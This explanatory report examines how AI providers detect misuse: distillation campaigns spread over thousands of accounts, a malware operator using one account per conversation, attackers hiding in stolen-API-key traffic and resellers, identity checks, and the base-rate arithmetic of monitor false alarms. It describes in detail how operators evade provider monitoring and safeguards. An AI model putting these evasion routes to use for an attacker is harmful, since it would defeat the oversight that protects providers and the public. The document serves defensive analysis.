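OpenAI described a similar campaign that month. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators were trying to extract protected reasoning, the record of how a model works through a prompt, which OpenAI withholds from users. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI first saw a low level of activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, about 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts that fitted the same pattern. OpenAI had counted 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it said it had fully disrupted the operation.

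The 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts, an average of only four each. A monitor that looked for unusually busy accounts would have missed most of them. An average this low was unusual compared with some of the campaigns against Claude, including ones by the Chinese companies Zhipu and Xiaomi.

| Campaign | Accounts or users | Requests or exchanges | Average for each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February 2026 | About 24,000 | More than 16 million | About 670 |
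| Zhipu, over ten days | 273 | 770,609 | About 2,800 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | About 270 |
| Moonshot, over ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 56 |
| OpenAI's case, over two days | About 4,000 | 16,000 | 4 |

The averages cover different periods, so they are not rates of use. But they show that an operator can keep each account's activity low by using more accounts, and that the provider may then have to compare requests across accounts.

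OpenAI could make that comparison because the prompts shared a distinctive feature. The shared feature is weaker evidence about who sent them, since unrelated people can learn the same trick. OpenAI said it was unclear whether all the activity was connected. It attributed a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot, but CyberScoop notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence.

Afterwards, OpenAI banned accounts, tightened its sign-up controls and expanded its network monitoring. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) reports that OpenAI now looks for connections in requests and account details, then acts against whole groups of accounts. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports that it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the number rose markedly over the summer. These figures concern distillation,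 and they measure the amount of enforcement, not its accuracy.

### Looking across several providers

An operator can also divide its work among model providers, so a provider that links all of the operator's accounts on its own service still sees only part of the operation. On 8 September 2026, the US intelligence agency NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory about distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the advisory named six Chinese companies and described millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

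According to the advisory, the companies sent requests to the models through the providers themselves, cloud companies, and unauthorised resellers. Some of their systems switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. The agencies therefore recommended that providers share information with each other and with the companies that run the networks and servers the requests pass through.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day, saying they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a common, neutral technique. The agencies also called distillation legitimate in itself. They objected to coordinated extraction, misuse of accounts and attempts to get around providers' controls.

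eSecurity Planet lists several warning signs, including sudden spikes, repetitive prompts and accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest. It adds that a large company's normal workload can produce some of the same signs. A business that uses a model to sort a million invoices will send a million similar requests, so high volume alone proves little.

### Why success against distillation may not transfer

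Copying a model by training another on its answers takes far more traffic than writing malware. The copier wants hundreds of thousands or millions of answers, which requires automation, many accounts and a way to pay for them, all of which tend to leave traces that the accounts share. A programmer developing one password stealer might need only a few hundred exchanges, no more than many honest programmers have in a month, and could spread them over a few dozen accounts.

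A provider investigating a small group of criminals would also lack some of the most useful evidence against distillers. The group has no published product plans to compare with its traffic, probably has no senior staff with public profiles, and doesn't need to send tens of thousands of variations of one prompt.

Even a single request to hide a program from antivirus software is suspicious, while a request to analyse data and explain the reasoning becomes suspicious only when thousands of similar ones arrive with it. The provider may therefore need to link fewer requests to identify a malware developer, provided that it finds the first one.

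### One conversation per account

The best-known test of linking a malware developer's accounts involved a Russian-speaking operator who used each account for a single conversation. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) names the case after how the operator distributed the malware, through a malicious copy of a popular tool that displays a crosshair in video games. People who downloaded the copy from a public code repository also installed the malware.

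Each conversation covered a small part of the project. The operator asked for help with a failing web request, with errors in the code that sent a message to a Telegram channel whenever the malware reached a new victim, and with moving the malware's control server to more reliable software. An honest programmer might ask about any of these things, but the operator also asked how to make Windows' built-in antivirus software ignore certain files.

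OpenAI attributes the discovery to its "scaled cyber abuse detection process", which it does not explain. "Scaled" suggests automation, but OpenAI does not say whether the process compared code, sign-up details or network addresses, how many accounts it linked, or how many conversations took place before the discovery.

The operator used a new account for each conversation but kept working on the same project. Parts of the same code probably appeared in several conversations, which would have let OpenAI match the operator's inputs across accounts. The temporary email addresses may also have helped, because a series of accounts that each hold one conversation about the same kind of program is a pattern OpenAI could detect. OpenAI has not confirmed either explanation.

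OpenAI also worked with the company that hosted the repository to remove it. The malware had probably already reached some victims, but OpenAI saw no sign that it had spread widely and thought it had caught the operation early. The case shows that operators who use disposable accounts can still be detected, but it doesn't show how often they avoid detection, because OpenAI can describe only the operators it found.

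### Attackers who use a customer's key

Linking connects new accounts to known bad ones. An attacker with a stolen API key doesn't need a new account, because the key gives access to one that belongs to an honest customer.

Anthropic describes a month-long campaign in spring 2026 that a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who breaks into computers for a political cause) ran entirely on stolen keys. The keys' owners had left them in software packages they published. The hacktivist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, spread requests over the keys so that the attacks blended with the owners' traffic. The targets included European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. At least 14 of the 42 organisations that the hacktivist tracked were broken into.

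The stolen key that criminals used for about three weeks came from a different campaign, which Anthropic calls GTG-50014. Anthropic suspects the criminals belong to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. They used the key to break into a French retail chain and look for weaknesses in an identity company, while continuing to attack an earlier victim.

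Anthropic points out that thieves can sell stolen keys or use them to run attacks at the owner's expense. Using a stolen key also helps the thief avoid suspicion, because the account carries the owner's good record.

A long record can still help the provider, because it shows what is normal for that key. Suppose a retailer uses its key only for a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries. The chatbot sends 10,000 requests a day, and a thief using the same key adds 200. That 2% increase would be hidden by the usual variation between weekdays and weekends, but even a few requests about another company's login system would stand out. The provider might also notice a new network address, a different model or activity at unusual hours.

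This works best for a key with one narrow use. A software company whose programmers use a coding agent all day may already send requests about servers, passwords and security tests, from many places and at all hours. A thief's requests could look normal among them.

A provider may also be able to link a stolen key to the thief's own account by recognizing the same work under both. While using the stolen key, one of the ShinyHunters suspects kept developing a website that sold stolen payment-card details. If the same project had earlier appeared under another account, the provider could have connected that account with the key. A Russian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 automatically switched from its own keys to a victim's during an attack, so the same task would have stopped under one key and continued under another. Anthropic does not say whether it used such clues or how it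 noticed any of the stolen keys.

A provider that suspects a key has been stolen can revoke it and warn the owner, who can best judge whether the strange requests came from a new product or an intruder. A new key may not be enough, because some malware that steals AI logins stays on the victim's computer and sends the criminals each new login after a reset. In that case, the owner also has to remove the malware.

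### Resellers break the link between account and person

Stolen keys often end up with unauthorised resellers, who sell access to models through accounts or keys they control. The resellers replace keys that run out. Anthropic found one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

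Linked accounts may have only a supplier in common. Some accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A malware developer who bought access from the same reseller would share payment details and network addresses with all three companies, and with any ordinary customers who wanted cheaper access. One developer's requests might also pass through many accounts. The tasks would then be the best remaining evidence, which is why Sun and colleagues designed their monitor to work without knowing who sent a request.

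Anthropic uses metadata and irregular activity to find resellers' accounts, then tries to identify the organisation behind the requests instead of banning accounts one at a time. The organisation can be difficult to identify. For example, Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax, apparently to collect other people's exchanges with Claude and OpenAI's models.

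Buyers may also be victims. GTG-50021, a group that spoke Russian and Ukrainian, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole their Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. An attacker's traffic could therefore appear to come from one of these customers.

Providers can try to make the resale of model access visible. 日本時事新聞 reports that, under rules in force since 20 November 2026, OpenAI must review and approve any service that gives other people direct access to its models. A company that only builds a model into its own app doesn't need approval. The rule lets OpenAI close an unapproved service without first proving what each of its customers did, though it won't stop criminals from reselling access.

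Broad action against shared accounts can also catch people who did nothing wrong. Many complaints about a wave of ChatGPT bans in November 2026 came from people who had shared subscriptions or resold access, but 机器之心 quotes users who said they had done neither. OpenAI had not explained the bans, so it is unclear whether faulty links between accounts caused them.

### Checking who the customer is

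Identity checks make each new account harder to get. The ScopeCreep operator needed only a temporary email address for each conversation. If every account had required an identity document, the operator would have needed a hundred people's documents for a hundred conversations, or would have had to reuse some, leaving a link between the accounts that shared them.

Anthropic does not require proof of identity from everyone, but it can ask for it when its systems detect signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from a country where it does not offer Claude. It bans accounts that fail the check. This approach spares most customers the check, but an account used for one harmless-looking conversation may never trigger it.

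Criminals can also pass identity checks with other people's documents. GTG-50020 automated sign-ups at financial exchanges and online marketplaces, passed the identity checks and stored the verified accounts for later. In a separate scheme, the group sent people to imitation verification pages connected to the real service. After the victims completed a genuine check, the group took over the verified session. An AI provider that relied on similar checks would have the same weakness, although AI companies did not run the ones in these schemes.

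Someone who steals an API key avoids the identity check, because the key's owner has already passed it. Identity checks are therefore much more useful against people who open many accounts themselves than against people who take over existing ones. A provider could ask for a new check when a key's use suddenly changes, but if a program is sending the requests overnight, nobody will be there to respond.

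### Verified access for security work

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's trusted-access programmes address the narrower problem of deciding who gets broader access for security work. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists an expansion of its Daybreak programme in August 2026 and an announcement aimed at "frontline defenders" in September.

A passport can establish who an applicant is, but the provider also wants to know whether they do security work and have permission for the particular job. The usual evidence for this is weak, including records of bug bounties, which many companies pay to outsiders who report flaws. One of the attackers in the ShinyHunters cases claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same attacker had broken into and extorted.

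Professional experience has similar limits. Anthropic identified two members of the espionage group GTG-10007 as undergraduates at a Chinese university. One had interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive operations job at another. Such people could apply under their real names with much the same qualifications as an honest applicant.

Stricter requirements would exclude more attackers, but also more defenders. A programme that relied on an employer's name would favour the staff of established companies over students, volunteers and independent researchers. Anthropic does not support use from China, Russia or Iran, so someone who protects a hospital's computers in one of those countries can't get approved access, whatever their qualifications or intentions.

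Researchers without advance approval may have trouble even with permitted work. According to 机器之心, OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" after the researcher took software apart to study it. OpenAI restored the account 11 days later, apologised and said it had never prohibited this kind of work. Advance approval might have prevented the mistake, if the researcher had qualified for it.

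Some criminals try to get approved accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic said that people most often set up fraudulent accounts through educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups. It had tightened verification for all three. By September, it reported that some groups were seeking restricted models through AI suppliers, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One group, GTG-50020, tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased version of Claude, and attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. It never got access to the model.

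Approved accounts still need monitoring, but the provider has more information to check their requests against. A company that tests other companies' defences normally agrees with each client which systems it may attack. If the provider has that list, it can notice when an approved account targets a system that isn't on it, whether the user is the tester or someone who stole the tester's login.

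## How many false alarms does monitoring raise, and what data does it need?

Almost all of a provider's customers are honest, so even a very accurate monitor may flag more honest customers than attackers. To tell them apart, the provider needs more evidence about each flagged customer, and much of that evidence is in conversations that some customers don't want the provider to keep.

### When attackers are rare

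The base rate is the share of cases that are malicious. *Base-Rate Fallacy* (Axelsson, 2000) showed how much it matters for intrusion detection systems, which search records of computer activity for break-ins.

Axelsson began with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 are sick, and 99 of them test positive. But so do 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, or about 10,000. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

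Intrusions can be rarer still. Axelsson imagined a site that produces a million records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and flags only one harmless record in 100,000, its precision is 66%. If it flags one harmless record in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%, a level at which Axelsson expected staff to stop caring about the alarm. Lowering recall has a much smaller effect: at the lower false-alarm rate, cutting it from 100% to 70% reduces precision only from 66% to 58%.

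In the lecture slides *Intrusion Detection*, Beznosov (2012) reprints this calculation and concludes that one should compare false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to detect. A false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 is high if it means 1,000 false alarms a day and only 20 true ones.

The general formula is Bayes' rule. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then *b* × *r* of all cases are malicious and flagged, and (1 − *b*) × *f* are harmless and flagged. Precision is the malicious part of the total:

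precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

This example uses hypothetical figures. Suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions in a month, and 100 of them are attempts to develop malware. Its monitor has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The monitor flags 95 malicious sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so its precision is just under 1%. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alarm, reviewing them all to find those 95 sessions takes about 840 hours.

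### Adding a second check

The provider can run a second classifier on the flagged sessions. If this classifier has a recall of 90%, a false positive rate of 1%, and errors independent of the first classifier's, it keeps about 86 of the 95 true alarms and only 100 of the 10,000 false ones. Precision rises to 46% and review time falls to about 15 hours, but the provider misses nine or ten more malicious sessions.

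| Monitor | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One classifier | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| One classifier with perfect recall | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| One classifier with a tenth of the false positive rate | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| Two classifiers with independent errors | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| Two classifiers, where the second repeats a fifth of the first's false alarms | 86 | 2,000 | 4.1% |

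The table includes the last row because the two classifiers' errors are probably not independent. Both classifiers read the same text, and their developers may have trained them on similar examples. If the first flags a penetration tester's question as malicious, the second probably will too. The second classifier may have a false positive rate of 1% on ordinary traffic, but the only harmless sessions it receives are those the first has wrongly flagged. The provider has to measure the second classifier's false positive rate on those sessions.

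A different kind of evidence should help more than a second reading of the same text. For example, the provider could check whether the account shares a payment card with one it has already banned. An account is no more likely to share a card with a banned one just because a classifier misjudged a piece of its code.

The precision a provider needs also depends on what it does with an alarm. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards would pass a request to a less capable model in under 5% of sessions. That figure is the share of sessions affected, not a false positive rate, but in the example it could mean up to 500,000 sessions a month. Many users will tolerate an occasional weaker answer, but no provider could ban customers at that rate.

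### Flags accumulate on honest accounts

Suppose the 10 million sessions come from 100,000 accounts with 100 sessions each, and the first classifier's false alarms are spread randomly across the sessions. A harmless account then has a 90.5% chance (0.999^100) of getting through all 100 sessions without a flag. So 9.5% of harmless accounts have at least one false flag, about 0.5% have at least two, and about 0.015% have at least three.

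If the provider banned every account with a flag, it would ban about 9,500 honest customers. Waiting for a second flag would reduce that to about 460, and a third to about 15. If ten attackers each ran ten of the 100 malicious sessions, all ten would almost certainly reach three flags. A three-flag rule would then have a precision of about 40% without a second classifier, but it would miss an attacker who needed only one or two sessions.

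False alarms are concentrated among certain customers. Suppose a security engineer's sessions set off the classifier 6.7% of the time, the rate Kramár and colleagues measured for one probe on harmless security questions. Over 100 sessions, the engineer has about a 97% chance of at least three flags. If 1,000 of the 100,000 customers do such work, the three-flag rule would pick out about 970 of them along with the ten attackers.

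A flag multiplies the odds of misuse by the recall divided by the false positive rate. For an average customer, that ratio is 95% / 0.1%, or 950, but for the engineer it is 95% / 6.7%, or about 14. If the engineer's flags all come from the same harmless project, the later ones add almost no evidence of misuse, but a monitor that simply counts flags would count each one as new evidence.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for company networks. Acting on every signal is wasteful because so few users are hackers, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies for responding to signals. A model provider can also gather more evidence by waiting, but the customer can keep collecting programs while it waits.

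### How much misuse goes unnoticed?

The example assumed a recall of 95%. A provider's real recall is unknown, because published cases are cases that somebody detected.

Guru and colleagues left out banned accounts with too little detail, so their cases aren't a random sample of those detected and probably under-represent attackers who revealed little. Selection can also distort trends. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second, and they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

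Total bans are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026. Anthropic had reported 1.45 million for the previous six months. The figures cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries. The nearly eightfold rise could come from more abuse, better detection, stricter enforcement or a few operators opening accounts in bulk.

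Some cases start with evidence from outside the provider. Anthropic says it learns of suspicious activity from intelligence partners and open sources as well as its own detection tools. Companies have also discovered malware that used a model hosted by another company. Google found PROMPTSTEAL, which sent its requests to Hugging Face, and SentinelOne found MalTerminal, which used an OpenAI model. These discoveries don't prove that Hugging Face or OpenAI had missed the misuse, since a provider may close an account without announcing it.

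Discoveries like these could still give a rough estimate of recall. Suppose outside researchers found 20 campaigns that had used a provider's model, and the provider could show that it had already banned the accounts behind eight of them. That would suggest a recall of about 40%. The true figure would be lower if outsiders and the provider tended to find the same careless attackers.

An independent auditor could also run simulated attacks through ordinary accounts, without warning the monitoring staff, and count how many they caught. This would measure recall directly, but only for the kinds of attack the auditor had thought of. The test would also need enough realistic legitimate use, because otherwise a provider could score well by flagging almost everyone.

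### What providers keep

A classifier can score a request without storing it, but any method that compares requests over time needs stored data. Many businesses have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the existing automated checks still run for these customers but evaluate each interaction individually.

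In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention on its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says this is because some attacks are visible only across many requests. It gives the examples of espionage campaigns and people who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. The rule now applies to six models, up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

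The table shows the main arrangements for business customers in late 2026. Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry are cloud services that let companies use other developers' models.

| Model and service | What the company keeps for monitoring | Who holds it | Main exception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable and Mythos models, from Anthropic | All prompts and outputs, for at least 30 days | Anthropic | Temporary zero retention on Fable models for eligible businesses |
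| OpenAI models, from OpenAI | Abuse logs that may include prompts and outputs, for up to 30 days | OpenAI | Zero retention for approved customers |
| OpenAI models, through Microsoft Foundry | Prompts and outputs selected for human review | Microsoft | No storage or human review for approved customers |
| Fable models, through Amazon Bedrock | All prompts and outputs, for up to 30 days | Amazon | Zero retention until 31 December 2026 for eligible customers |
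| OpenAI's hosted models, through Amazon Bedrock | Prompts and outputs that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days | Amazon | Zero retention for eligible customers on request |

Anthropic may store a flagged session for up to two years, even if the customer has a zero-retention contract, according to its *API and data retention*. It keeps the classifier's scores for up to seven years.

Some malware projects last longer than a thirty-day retention period. If a customer requests a browser-data parser and then a file uploader two months later, and neither request looks suspicious enough to flag, the provider will have deleted the first before the second arrives. Keeping data longer would help detect slow projects, but a breach of the provider's systems would then expose more data from honest customers.

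OpenAI can also make a model ineligible for zero retention for a specific customer if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store the content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. Most customers are unaffected, but OpenAI has to tell the affected customer in writing beforehand, which also warns any customer who is misusing the model.

### Who reads the conversations?

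Providers use automated review first and people for what remains. Microsoft describes the sequence for OpenAI models on its cloud service:

1. Classifiers score prompts and outputs for harmful content.
2. Software looks at the customer's pattern of use, including how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the conduct seems deliberate. Repeated jailbreak attempts raise the score.
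3. An AI model reviews a sample of the flagged material, without storing it.
4. If the automated review isn't confident enough, an authorised employee may read the material.
5. If Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem before losing access.

Microsoft lets customers with very sensitive data apply to turn off storage and human review. It may still run automated review while the model works, and may limit a customer's access if that review suggests severe or recurring abuse. Microsoft may then ask the customer to turn human review back on to reduce the risk of suspension. It warns that detection without human review "may be less accurate". This is consistent with the arithmetic, since at a precision of 1%, somebody or something has to clear 99 honest customers for each attacker flagged, and a person can't do that without reading what the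 monitor read.

Anthropic says its staff can't read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

### Models on other companies' clouds

When a business uses a model through a cloud company, the model's developer may not see any of that use. Microsoft does not make prompts or outputs available to OpenAI. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, states that Amazon does not share the data it retains with the models' developers.

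InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that when Fable 5 came out, customers using it on Bedrock had to let Amazon send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, where people could review them. Securosis, a security research firm, objected that keeping data inside Amazon's systems had been much of the reason to use Bedrock. AWS's *Data retention* now describes the setting that allowed this sharing as a legacy one that no longer causes any. Amazon now stores the data and does the human review that Anthropic requires. It keeps no data for older models such as Claude Opus 4.8.

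This protects the customer's data but splits the evidence between companies. Anthropic may hold half of an operator's project and Amazon the other half, even if the same model wrote both. But Amazon sells access to models from several developers, so it could in principle notice one customer spreading a project across them, which no single developer could do.

The arrangements can differ even within one cloud. In Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft monitors the use of OpenAI's models, while Anthropic is responsible for processing Claude customers' data.

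### The privacy objection

Businesses had good reasons to resist Anthropic's 30-day rule. A law firm's prompts may contain privileged documents, and a drug company's may contain safety reports that only certain people may read. A bank that lets a new company store its data may have to notify all its customers and change its contracts. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes a risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

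Anthropic first replied that it would limit access to the data, delete it after 30 days in most cases and never train on it without permission. That didn't satisfy organisations whose rules forbid an outside company from holding the data at all.

Both companies then designed systems that separate monitoring from storage. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August 2026. The customer keeps the conversations on its own infrastructure, or OpenAI stores them under encryption keys that only the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI an alert with a category and severity but no content. The customer receives the full alert and can share more with OpenAI, for example to appeal.

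In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described a similar system, designed with more than 100 customers. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic that the customer can store in its own cloud account. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications, but the real-time classifiers still apply, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

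These systems suit cases of stolen keys very well, because the alert goes straight to the victim. They also help with false alarms, because a bank's security staff know whether the bank ordered a penetration test.

These arrangements are weaker if the customer is the attacker, since a criminal who receives the alert has no reason to act on it. OpenAI can still use the category and severity to decide whether to cut off access, and both companies can limit eligibility to businesses they know. But a provider that sees only "cyber, high severity" can't check for itself whether the alarm is false. Linking accounts across customers is presumably also harder when each customer holds its records under its own keys.

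### What a false alarm costs

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the provider does and whether it tells the user. A researcher who doesn't know that a request was downgraded may take the weaker model's failure to find a flaw as evidence that the software is safe. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that, after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic agreed within days to notify users when it rejected or downgraded a request for national security reasons.

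A ban is worse because it stops all of the user's work, including work unrelated to the flag. The security researcher whom OpenAI wrongly banned lost access for 11 days. If a company's product depends on one account, a mistaken ban can also cut off its customers.

Anthropic lets banned users appeal through a form, and its safeguards staff review the case. For the second half of 2025, the company reported 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals, or about 3%. That rate is a poor estimate of the share of bans that were wrong, because some honest users won't bother to appeal, attackers can appeal too, and the same company decides both the ban and the appeal.

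Security researchers find it particularly hard to clear themselves. Their conversations do contain malware and exploits, so reviewing the text again may only confirm the alert. The evidence in their favour, such as a client's written permission, is usually outside the conversation, and they may not be free to show it. A large bank can have its own staff review an alert before anyone loses access, but an independent researcher has to rely on the provider's review.
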